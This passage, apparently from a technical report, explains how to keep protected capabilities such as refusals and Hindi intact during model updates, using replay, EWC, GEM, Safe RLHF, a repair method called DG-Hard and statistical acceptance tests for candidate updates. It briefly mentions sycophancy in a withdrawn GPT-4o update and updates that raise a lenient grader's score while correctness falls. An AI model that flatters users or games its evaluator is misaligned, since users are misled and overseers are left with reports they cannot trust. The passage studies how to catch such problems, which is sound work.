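Conversely, a change in form can look like lost knowledge, as with the coding models that added code to their answers. Some models trained on code reasoning also gave a number when the test required the letter next to it. Harmon and colleagues had another language model read the answers, and it found some correct ones that the automatic scoring had missed. Still, a change in format is a real regression for a program that depends on the old format. Changes in tone can matter just as much. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that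 had made the model too eager to please.

### Do broad benchmark suites solve the problem?

The obvious remedy for narrow testing is to run a broad suite of benchmarks on every candidate. CapTrack, one such suite, detected the multilingual loss that two respected benchmarks had missed. Only 5% of the pairs of measures in CapTrack were strongly correlated, so a good result on one test is usually weak evidence about the others.

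But developers often reduce a suite to one average, where gains can again cancel losses. When Thede and colleagues averaged all of CapTrack's benchmarks, models with almost no overall change often had substantial losses in robustness, default behaviour or long conversations. Scoring each capability separately solves this, although gains and losses can still cancel within a benchmark unless the developer compares individual answers.

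Public suites also leave out much of what people use a system for. None contains a particular hospital's discharge letters or a company's refund policy. Developers can write tests from their own users' requests, but these mostly cover uses the developers already know about.

Broad test suites also tend to have few questions for each capability. CapTrack samples the larger benchmarks to keep the cost down, and its test of unsafe requests has only 200 prompts. If an update flipped 8% of the verdicts on a test of that size, counting flips in either direction, a change in the overall score of less than about four percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

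Adding more tests also makes false alarms more likely. CapTrack has 52 measures. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a loss, an update that harmed nothing would set off 2.6 alarms on average, and at least one 93% of the time if the errors were independent. A developer could keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring stronger evidence from each test. On a 1,000-question test like the one above, the smallest drop that raised an alarm would then grow from about 1.5 to 2.8 points, so more real losses would go unnoticed. Testing a few capabilities with many more questions each would reduce both kinds of error, but the developer would have to decide beforehand which capabilities to test this way.

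## Which training methods keep protected capabilities intact?

No training method can guarantee that an update will leave every protected capability intact, but several reduce the damage. Replay has the best evidence on language models. Training on the model's own outputs also helps when the model can already produce some good answers. The classic penalties and constraints of 2016 and 2017 were designed for much smaller networks and have a weaker record on current models. A recent repair method can undo part of the damage after training. All these methods apply to updates that change a model's weights.

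### Replay

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data:

$$D_{\text{mix}}=(1-\rho)\,D_{\text{new}}+\rho\sum_j w_j R_j$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the training mixture that is replay data, $R_j$ is the replay data for old task $j$, and $w_j$ is that task's share of the replay data. Training steps then use gradients from the old tasks as well as the new one, which counteracts changes that would harm performance on the old tasks.

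Developers who adapt someone else's model rarely have its original training data, but Marek and colleagues showed that the model can write replay text itself. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho and colleagues studied which tasks this text should cover and whether it also protects performance on other tasks.

The researchers drew up a task bank that listed each task to protect, with a description and sometimes a few examples. Before the update, a frozen copy of the model generated questions and answers for these tasks. The researchers then trained the model on a mix of this generated data and the new examples. They checked the format of the generated answers but not their accuracy, so this kind of replay can also preserve the old model's mistakes.

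The bank contained four public tests: MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). The researchers kept four other tests out of every decision about replay. These covered science questions, two kinds of everyday reasoning and arithmetic word problems. They then trained three Qwen3 models on 1,024 medical exam questions, with five runs for each method.

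| Results on the four held-out tests | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change without replay (points) | −6.0 | −4.4 | −3.5 |
| With stored examples of the bank tasks | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| With examples written by the old model | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Retention with the better half of the bank (%) | 84.3 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Retention with the whole bank (%) | 88.7 | 93.3 | 96.0 |

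Replay reduced the average loss at every size, and replay data written by the old model eliminated it. Each time, the score on one of the four tests still fell, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Retention was 3.0 to 4.4 points higher with the whole bank than with the better half, but this comparison doesn't measure the improvement over training without replay. The models learned 0.3 to 0.6 points less medicine with the whole bank.

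The old model's own examples may have worked better than stored ones because they didn't require the model to imitate answers from other sources. This explanation would fit the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues, in which ordinary training on another model's documents increased forgetting.

In those comparisons, replay came on top of the new examples. When Cho and colleagues fixed the total at 256 examples and gave 59 of them to replay, the 4-billion-parameter model forgot less but also learned less:

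| | Gain on medical questions (points) | Initially correct answers lost on held-out tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | +1.17 | 5.7 |
| Stored examples | +0.98 | 3.8 |
| Answers written by the old model | +0.49 | 3.5 |

These are averages of only two runs, and the differences in learning are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a developer with a fixed training budget should expect some trade-off of this kind.

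The learning rate can matter as much as replay. In another experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without replay on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, which asks for the position a text takes on a topic:

| Learning rate | New task (points) | Average of held-out tests (points) | Worst held-out test (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0 |
| $3\times10^{-7}$ | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7 |
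| $10^{-6}$ | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2 |
| $10^{-5}$ | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9 |

The lowest learning rate gave the largest gain and the least forgetting. The highest rate reduced performance on everything, including the new task. With only two runs per rate, the small gain at $3\times10^{-7}$ is probably noise. The safe range depends on the model and the training setup, since the 4-billion-parameter model gained almost 28 points on the same task at $10^{-5}$. Developers need to try several rates on their own model before concluding that an update must cause forgetting.

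A model can sometimes help choose what to replay. When Cho and colleagues told the largest model about the coming medical update and let it pick two of the four bank tasks, retention was 95.7%, against 92.9% with random picks. The smaller models' picks did no better than random ones. In a single run, a model that proposed new tasks for the bank got worse at medicine and at all four held-out tests. There was no comparison run with the original bank, so it is unclear whether the new tasks caused the decline. A single trial of two successive updates gave mixed results, so the study doesn't show whether the protection lasts over many updates.

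Replay adds computation, but the increase can be modest. Marek and colleagues usually made the replay batch a quarter the size of the batch of new text. With replay, their small models could also train at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so they reached the same loss on the new task sooner.

### Penalties on change

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

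$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ is the Fisher information, which estimates the weight's importance. It is calculated by averaging squared gradients, and near a minimum of the old loss it equals the curvature.

In the earlier two-weight example, the importance of $x$ is therefore 10 and that of $y$ is 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, training minimizes

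$$\tfrac12\left((x-1)^2+(y-1)^2\right)+\tfrac12\left(10x^2+0.1y^2\right)$$

Setting the slope in each direction to zero gives $x-1+10x=0$ and $y-1+0.1y=0$, so $x=1/11\approx0.09$ and $y=1/1.1\approx0.91$. Training on both losses together reaches the same point, where the new loss is 0.42 and the old loss is 0.08 instead of 5.05. A penalty that treated both weights equally and allowed the same damage to the old task would leave the new loss at 0.76.

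A stronger penalty protects the old task more but limits learning on the new one. With $\lambda=10$, the old loss would be 0.01 and the new loss 0.62. The example also overstates how well EWC works, because its old loss is exactly quadratic, so the penalty matches it exactly. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old loss near the old weights, and it leaves out interactions between weights.

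Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on pictures of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. A small network learned several of these tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network could not learn the second task properly. They then trained an agent on ten Atari games, switching between them. An agent with ordinary training never mastered more than one game at a time, while the agent with EWC learned several. The EWC agent also had a few weights reserved for each game and a short-term memory of recent play.

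EWC has done worse on recent models. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), EWC reduced forgetting only by severely limiting what the model learned. The researchers were promoting a competing method, so they may not have tuned EWC as carefully as their own. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) tested a model that handles images and text. By the end of a training sequence, the model had lost 91% of its gain on one visual reasoning task with standard EWC, and 27% with a corrected version.

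Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning moves the weights too far for the curvature estimate to hold, as the results of *RL's Razor* suggest. EWC also requires the developer to store the old weights and an importance value for each one, which takes a lot of storage in a model with billions of weights.

A KL penalty limits changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights, so the weights can change a lot as long as the predictions stay similar. In reinforcement learning, developers usually apply the penalty to prompts from the new task. Marek and colleagues applied it to old text, which protects old abilities more directly.

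In a 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages, applying a KL penalty on old text led to the least forgetting, and ordinary next-word training on old text did slightly worse. If the model wrote the old text itself, both methods push the weights in the same direction on average. But each step of ordinary training is noisier because it treats the word in the text as the only right answer, while the KL penalty preserves the probabilities of all possible next words.

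### Hard constraints

A penalty lets training damage an old task if the gain on the new one is large enough. In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed a stricter method called gradient episodic memory (GEM). It stores some examples of each old task and changes any training step that would raise the loss on them.

The calculation for one old task is short. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new loss and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on the stored examples. By the earlier formula for one training step, a small step along $-\tilde g$ won't raise the old loss as long as $g_{\text{old}}\cdot\tilde g\ge 0$. If $g$ meets this condition, training uses it unchanged. Otherwise GEM looks for the closest gradient that does:

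$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\|\tilde g-g\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_{\text{old}}\cdot\tilde g\ge 0$$

The closest solution lies on the boundary of the allowed region and has the form $\tilde g=g+v\,g_{\text{old}}$ for some positive number $v$. Requiring $g_{\text{old}}\cdot\tilde g=0$ gives $v=-\,g\cdot g_{\text{old}}/\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2$, and therefore

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

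This removes the part of the step that conflicts with the old task and keeps the rest.

In the two-weight example, the first training step moved the weights to $(0.1,0.1)$, where the old gradient is $(1,0.01)$ and the new one is $(-0.9,-0.9)$. The formula changes the new gradient to about $(0.009,-0.891)$, so the second step moves almost entirely in $y$. The old loss then rises by 0.0004 instead of 0.13, and the new loss falls about half as much as it would without the formula. But GEM can't prevent the damage from the first step, because the old gradient is zero at the old optimum and the constraint therefore allows a step in any direction, whatever the curvature.

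GEM has to satisfy one constraint for each old task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested it on 20 tasks made from rotated pictures of digits, showing the network each example once. Final accuracy averaged 86% with GEM, 55% with EWC and 53% with ordinary training. With GEM, accuracy on earlier tasks also rose by an average of 5 points after the network first learned them. But training with GEM took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for ordinary training, because every step required computing a gradient for each earlier task.

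Each constraint also leaves fewer directions for learning. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) notes that with many old tasks, the network may learn new ones very poorly. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) reduces computation by replacing all the constraints with a single one on the average loss across old tasks. This is a serious weakness for protected capabilities, because a step could damage Hindi as long as it improved refusals by at least as much. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) criticizes GEM for using its stored examples only to restrict training steps, never to improve performance on the old tasks.

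Recent research on language models often uses GEM as a baseline or adapts it. For instance, *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (2026) applies similar constraints to low-rank adapters. GEM's original results come from small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence that it would protect a large language model.

Another approach sets a limit on each protected loss and adjusts the strength of each penalty during training to meet it. Write $J(\theta)$ for performance on the target, $C_k(\theta)$ for the loss or cost on protected capability $k$, and $d_k$ for its limit. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

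$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda_k\ge 0}\ \Big[-J(\theta)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(C_k(\theta)-d_k\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between improving the model and updating the multipliers $\lambda_k$. A capability's multiplier rises while its loss exceeds the limit, which gives that capability more weight in training, and falls towards zero while its loss is below the limit. In the two-weight example, a developer who would accept an old loss of at most 0.05 could set that limit directly. The multiplier would settle near 1.8, and the new loss would be 0.46.

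Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used this form with a single multiplier, for harm. They asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used these judgments to train one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. They then trained Alpaca-7B to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. After three rounds of training, human evaluators judged it more helpful and less harmful.

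Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so their method, Safe RLHF, limits the average predicted harm instead. This means very safe answers can offset some harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, and proposes a method that gives a probabilistic one.

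Developers who give each protected capability its own multiplier usually set its margin in test accuracy, such as a two-point drop in Hindi, but training needs a loss or a predicted score. *Replay on Demand* (2026) cautions that changes in a model's loss on text don't always translate into changes in its capabilities. A candidate could therefore meet every limit in training and still exceed a margin in testing.

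### Training on the model's own outputs

A developer can also reduce forgetting by training a model on its own successful attempts. *RL's Razor* found that this usually keeps the model closer to its old behaviour than training it to imitate outside answers. The simplest method is to sample several answers from the model, train on the correct ones, and sample again as the model changes.

Self-distillation can provide more detailed feedback. The student model writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards those of a teacher that also sees extra information $c$, such as a worked example:

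$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before position $t$. Some versions measure the KL divergence in the other direction. Because the student writes the answers, it gets corrections in the situations its own behaviour leads to.

Cho and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, *Retaining by Doing* and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, that also found more forgetting with supervised fine-tuning than with training on the model's own outputs. They note that some forgetting can remain. But in the 20-fact experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, training on the model's own outputs preserved fewer of the earlier facts than supervised training on varied examples did. Self-distillation may work better for skills the model partly has than for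 facts that contradict what it knows.

This training can also be slow, because the model has to write answers as it learns. And if the training depends on successful attempts, the model must already succeed sometimes. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt, eight independent attempts would all fail about 92% of the time, so most problems would provide no correct answer to learn from. A developer might then train the model on outside examples first, which brings back the risk of forgetting.

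### Limiting or repairing the change

A low-rank adapter limits an update to a small set of directions by writing the change to a weight matrix as $\Delta W=BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But the adapter doesn't limit how far the weights move in the directions it can use, and an old ability may depend on those directions.

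The evidence on adapters is mixed, so using one does not reliably protect existing capabilities by itself. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematics, using an adapter led to less learning and more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. But in two larger models, Abro and Tahir found that adapters avoided most of the forgetting that full fine-tuning caused.

A sparse update changes only some of the weights. A developer can encourage sparsity during training with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the changes and pushes many of them to zero. The developer can also prune the finished update by returning selected weights to their old values.

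*Spectral Unforgetting*, which Abro and Tahir published in May 2026, introduces a different repair, called DG-Hard. It needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, it takes the difference $\Delta$ and splits it into simple patterns:

$$\Delta=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The singular value $s_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. DG-Hard removes the weak patterns, keeps those stronger than a threshold $\tau$, and adds what remains to the old weights:

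$$W^{*}=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_{s_i>\tau}s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The threshold $\tau$ comes from a statistical method for separating a signal from random noise, and for a square matrix it is about 2.86 times the median singular value. Abro and Tahir argue that what the model learned about the target is concentrated in a few strong patterns, while thousands of small training steps leave noise that damages other abilities.

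They tested this on the 14 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct described at the start. For each method, the table gives the share of the damage on other benchmarks that it repaired or avoided, the share of accidental improvements it kept, and its target score as a percentage of the score after full fine-tuning.

| Method | Damage repaired or avoided (%) | Accidental gains kept (%) | Target score kept (%) |
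|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Averaging the old and new weights (WiSE-FT) | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| L1 penalty during training | 79.3 | 38.7 | 98.6 |
| Low-rank adapter | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |
| Pruning 90% of the update (FAPM) | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |

DG-Hard had the best overall balance, mainly because it kept more of the accidental gains. An L1 penalty would have done about as well for a developer who cares only about the target and the protected capabilities. The last column may overstate how well the methods work. If fine-tuning raised a score from 75% to 80% and the repair lowered it to 76%, the model would have kept 95% of its score but only a fifth of its gain.

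In the most severe case, training Qwen on medical questions cut its score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard recovered 88% of that loss, bringing the score back to about 82%, and averaging the weights recovered 92% of it. Overall, DG-Hard gave the best balance on six of the seven Qwen versions, while averaging did best on four of the seven Llama versions.

DG-Hard also restored some of the safety behaviour that fine-tuning had weakened. In one Llama version, fine-tuning lowered refusals of harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair brought them back to 84.0%. However, the model's answers still scored almost twice as high for harmfulness as before the update. In one Qwen version, fine-tuning raised refusals from 95.0% to 99.5%, but the repair lowered them to 91.5%, below the original rate. Developers therefore have to test safety again after a repair.

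The assumption that damage lies in the weak patterns may not always hold. Palit and colleagues taught a model new facts, then restored most of the facts it had stopped recalling by removing one dominant direction from each weight change. DG-Hard would probably have kept that direction. Abro and Tahir did not compare DG-Hard with replay, so it is unclear whether a repair could replace replay. But DG-Hard takes only minutes on one graphics processor for models of this size and needs no training data, so it is easy to try on a candidate that fails its tests.

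### Capabilities outside the protected data

Each of these methods protects the capabilities represented in the developer's data or constraints, but protects others only partly. In the C-STANCE experiment by Cho and colleagues, replaying more old tasks better preserved accuracy on four held-out tests. Without replay, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these tests fell by an average of 4.3 points. Replaying one old task reduced the loss only to 4.0 points, but replaying all four tasks in the bank produced a gain of 1.1 points. The model learned the new task equally well each time.

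That protection extended to tests outside the bank, but those tests resembled the ones inside it. All eight required choosing an option or giving a short numerical answer. The result doesn't show that replaying exam questions and school mathematics would preserve refusals, tool use or long conversations.

Penalties and constraints have the same limit. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used MMLU questions to estimate which weights EWC should protect. Weights that matter to other abilities but not to those questions would get little protection. GEM can detect only conflicts with its stored examples, and Safe RLHF limits only the kinds of harm that its cost model has learned to recognize. DG-Hard and training on the model's own outputs don't need a list of protected tasks, so a developer can't direct them towards a particular capability.

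Protecting one behaviour can damage a related one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that replaying safe responses made Mistral refuse far more harmless requests. A developer who wants to protect both behaviours should also include harmless requests with helpful answers in the replay data, and test the candidate on harmful and harmless requests that are not in that data.

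## What should an update have to show before it is accepted?

An update should produce a real gain on its target, reduce any protected capability by no more than a stated amount, and pass every mandatory check. A test covers only a sample of what a system does, so an acceptance rule must also specify how strong the evidence has to be. The rule applies to changes to weights, prompts, skills or tools.

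### Three conditions

Write $Q_k(V)$ for the average score that version $V$ would get on capability $k$ across all questions of the relevant kind, including those outside the test. Let $I$ be the incumbent, $C$ the candidate and $R$ the reference version, which may be the incumbent or an earlier version. For a target $t$, the rule requires

$$Q_t(C)-Q_t(I)\ge\delta$$

$$Q_k(C)-Q_k(R)\ge-\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every protected capability }k$$

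$$G_m(C)=\text{pass}\quad\text{for every mandatory check }m$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest gain worth having, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the non-inferiority margin for capability $k$. A mandatory check is a pass-or-fail requirement, for instance that an agent can't send data to unapproved addresses. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) states nearly the same rule, but allows several targets and requires a gain of $\delta$ on at least one.

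The company described at the start wants better coding and protects refusals and Hindi, with margins of 1 and 2 points respectively. Suppose it also requires a coding gain of at least 3 points. Three candidate updates produce the changes below, which we treat as exact for now.

| Change in points | Required | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (target) | at least +3 | +8 | +1 | +5 |
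| Refusals of harmful requests | at least −1 | −3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hindi | at least −2 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| Data access check | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Average change | | +1.7 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Decision | | keep incumbent | keep incumbent | accept |

Only candidate C meets every condition, although it has the smallest average gain.

### Why not a weighted sum?

A simpler rule would combine the changes into one number, $U=\sum_k w_k\Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is the change in capability $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. With equal weights, this rule would choose candidate A. If the incumbent refused 97% of harmful requests, candidate A would refuse 94% and so give harmful answers twice as often. Giving refusals three times the weight of coding would block candidate A, but another candidate could lose the same 3 points and still pass by gaining 10 in coding. With any finite weight, a large enough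 gain can outweigh a loss of safety.

Companies that test changes to their apps face the same choice. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) note in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that many companies combine their measures into a single criterion, which takes a lot of research to design and can be hard to interpret. Spotify, where they work, separates the measures it wants to improve from "guardrails", which must not fall by more than a given margin. In one example, a team that wants people to play more music uses podcast listening as a guardrail, in case the extra music only replaces podcasts.

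Some AI systems mix the two approaches. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that learns from its own experience. The system has separate criteria for replacing a model in each operating context, but its gate for individual updates uses a combined score, followed by an online comparison with the incumbent and human approval. The combined score could miss a loss in one context, leaving the later steps to catch it.

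A weighted sum is still a reasonable way to choose among candidates that meet all three conditions. The decision is harder when a candidate gains 30 points in coding but loses 1.1 points in refusals, just over the margin of 1. Accepting it would deliberately trade safety for coding, so the people responsible for safety should make that decision openly, then set a new margin before the next test.

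### PowerPlay

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes an early and very strict acceptance rule. PowerPlay is a design for a program that invents tasks for itself and modifies itself to solve them. The program keeps a modification only if the new version solves a task that the old one couldn't and still solves every previously solved task. In the terms used here, the required gain is one more solved task and the margin on every earlier task is zero.

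Retesting takes longer as the record grows. Schmidhuber suggests noting which parts of the program each task uses and, after a change, retesting only the tasks that use the changed parts. This could work for an agent with separate tools, but it would save little in a language model, whose abilities share the same weights.

Schmidhuber expected that new tasks the program could learn without forgetting old ones would become harder to find, and he proposed softer versions of the rule. One adds up the costs of solving all the tasks and accepts a modification if the total falls by a minimum amount. Like a weighted sum, it has the weakness that the program can forget a task if it gains enough on others. Another version accepts a modification if the probability of forgetting any earlier solution is below a set limit. Language models need a rule closer to this second version, because even an unchanged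 model's answers vary from run to run.

### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Many developers would accept an update if testing showed no statistically significant drop. Suppose the incumbent correctly answers 160 of 200 questions (80%), and the candidate correctly answers 150 of a different 200 (75%). The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{200}}\approx0.042$$

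The drop is $z=0.05/0.042\approx1.2$ standard errors, short of the 1.96 that the usual test requires. But the result is compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 3-point gain, so a developer with a 2-point margin has learned very little. This rule also makes it easier to get an update accepted by testing less, because with only 20 questions per version, even a fall from 80% to 55% would not be significant.

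Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three ways of using an estimated change $\hat\Delta$ with standard error $\text{SE}$:

$$\text{observed loss within the margin:}\quad \hat\Delta\ge-\varepsilon$$

$$\text{no significant harm:}\quad \hat\Delta+1.645\,\text{SE}\ge-\varepsilon$$

$$\text{non-inferiority:}\quad \hat\Delta-1.645\,\text{SE}\ge-\varepsilon$$

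The last two rules differ only in one sign, but greater uncertainty makes the "no significant harm" rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder to pass. Suppose an update causes a true loss of 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. The update would pass the "no significant harm" rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule 0.08% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated updates with up to 32 protected capabilities and 512 test items for each. In every harmful update, one capability fell by 2.2 points, slightly more than a 2-point margin, and any others rose by 8 points.

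| Harmful updates accepted (%) | 1 capability | 8 capabilities | 32 capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss within the margin | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| No significant harm | 92.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The "no significant harm" rule got worse as the number of capabilities grew because its correction for false alarms required stronger evidence of harm from each test. The violation in this simulation was only 0.2 points, so each wrong acceptance would have done little harm, but the same correction would also make larger losses harder to detect.

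### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

In a non-inferiority test, the developer starts by assuming that the candidate is worse than the margin allows, and accepts it only if the data make that unlikely. To do this, the developer calculates a lower confidence bound on the change and checks that the bound is above $-\varepsilon$.

The necessary number of test items depends on how many results change between versions. If both versions answer the same $n$ items and a share $p$ of the results change, with gains and losses in balance, the earlier formula for the standard error becomes $\sqrt{p/n}$. For a 5% test with an 80% chance of accepting a candidate that has not changed on average, the number of items is

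$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With a margin of 2 points and 4% of the results changing, a candidate with no true loss needs about 620 items for an 80% chance of passing. It would then pass if it lost at most four more answers than it gained. A candidate with a true loss of 1 point is still within the margin, but it would need about 2,500 items for the same chance.

Testing both versions on the same items greatly reduces the number of items needed. If each version were tested on its own items and had an accuracy of 80%, the developer would need about 4,950 items per version instead of 620.

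The assumption that 4% of results change may be optimistic. In the continued pretraining experiments by Öncel and colleagues, about 3% to 35% of answers about old news flipped between right and wrong, depending on the model and the type of question. At those rates, the same test would need about 500 to 5,500 items. A developer can estimate the share of results that change from an earlier update before choosing the test size.

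The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Ten questions about one document, or ten steps from one conversation, tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions.

An equivalence test requires the change to be above $-\varepsilon$ and below $+\varepsilon$, and the candidate must pass a one-sided test for each bound. This suits behaviour that can go wrong in either direction, such as the length of answers or how often an assistant asks for clarification. In the example with 4% of results changing, an equivalence test would need about 860 items. Most protected capabilities need only a non-inferiority test, because an improvement in a capability such as Hindi is not a reason to reject an update.

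The target needs a test of the same kind, with a lower bound on the gain above $\delta$, because an observed gain of 3 points doesn't establish a true gain of 3 points. If the company requires 3 points, the candidate has truly gained 5, and 20% of the coding results change, the test would need about 3,050 tasks for an 80% chance of acceptance. A target can need more tasks than a protected capability because a successful update changes many of the target's results.

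### Several tests and several candidates

If a candidate must pass a separate test for each of five protected capabilities, a developer can keep the risk of accepting a harmful candidate at 5% without making each test stricter. Suppose accuracy in Hindi has fallen too far. The candidate can be accepted only if it passes the Hindi test, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only reduce that chance. Zhang and colleagues and Schultzberg and colleagues both give this result, which holds even if the test results are correlated.

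The extra tests make it harder for good updates to pass. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless update, the update will pass all five only 33% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable risk of rejecting a good update among the tests. To keep that risk at 20% with five tests, each test may wrongly reject a good update 4% of the time. This raises the earlier requirement of 620 items per capability to about 1,150.

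Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that improved each of 32 protected capabilities by 1 point. The update passed the non-inferiority rule only 24% of the time with 512 items per capability, but almost every time with 2,048.

If a gain on any one target is enough for acceptance, each additional target gives a useless update another chance to pass by luck. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the 5% risk of accepting a useless update among the targets, so each of five targets would need a test at the 1% level.

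Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass. When Zhang and colleagues ran 100 slightly harmful candidates through the same uncorrected non-inferiority test, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the allowed 5% risk of a false pass among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simplest solution is to choose one candidate on development data and run the final test only on that one. If it fails, a repaired version counts as a new candidate and needs either new test items or a testing plan that allowed for repeated attempts from the start.

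### Evidence-Governed Adoption

Lonkar's proposal, published in November 2026, applies these ideas to an agent that keeps proposing changes to itself. It was written mainly for changes to prompts, memory, tools and workflows, though the same tests can apply to weights. Each candidate goes through the following steps:

1. The developer sets the targets, protected capabilities, margins and mandatory checks.
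2. The agent or developer produces a candidate and freezes it.
3. An audit tests the candidate and the version it is compared with on fresh items that played no part in building the candidate.
4. A separate sample measures whether the evaluator favours the candidate.
5. A candidate that passes the statistical tests and mandatory checks goes into limited use, and replaces the incumbent if it also does well there.

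The correction for a lenient evaluator addresses a problem that larger tests can't solve. If another language model grades the answers and gives higher scores to confident writing, an update that makes the agent sound more confident can raise its score without improving its work. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that scores used to accept updates can rise even while correctness, measured by an outside standard, falls.

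Lonkar's method compares the everyday evaluator with a more trustworthy reference procedure, such as a program that checks the result or human graders who don't know which version they are grading. On $n$ fresh items, let $\bar d$ be the average change according to the everyday evaluator. On $m$ separate calibration items, let $\bar w$ be the average amount by which this evaluator overstates the change. The lower bound on the change is

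$$L=\left(\bar d-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}\right)-\left(\bar w+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e)}{m}}\right)$$

where $e$ is the allowed chance of error for each of the two parts. Both square roots come from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores within a known range. The calibration term has an 8 instead of a 2 because the difference between two evaluators can vary over twice as wide a range. The candidate passes the target test if $L\ge\delta$, and a protected test if $L\ge-\varepsilon_k$.

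Calibration has to be repeated for each candidate, since the next update might please the evaluator in a different way.

The method also shares one error budget among all the candidates an agent will ever propose. If every candidate had its own 5% risk, an agent that proposed 20 harmful updates would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Lonkar gives candidate number $j$ an error allowance of

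$$e_j=\frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2j^2M}$$

for each part of each test, where $\alpha$ is the total budget and $M$ is the number of tests per candidate. The sum of $1/j^2$ over all candidates is $\pi^2/6$, so the total for evaluation and calibration is exactly $\alpha$, however many candidates follow. The first candidate receives 61% of the budget and the tenth receives 0.6%. The count never restarts, even after a rejection.

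This protection takes a lot of data. With a total budget of 0.05 and five tests, an error radius of 2 points requires the following numbers of items for each test:

| | Evaluation items | Calibration items |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 29,000 | 116,000 |
| Tenth candidate | 52,000 | 208,000 |

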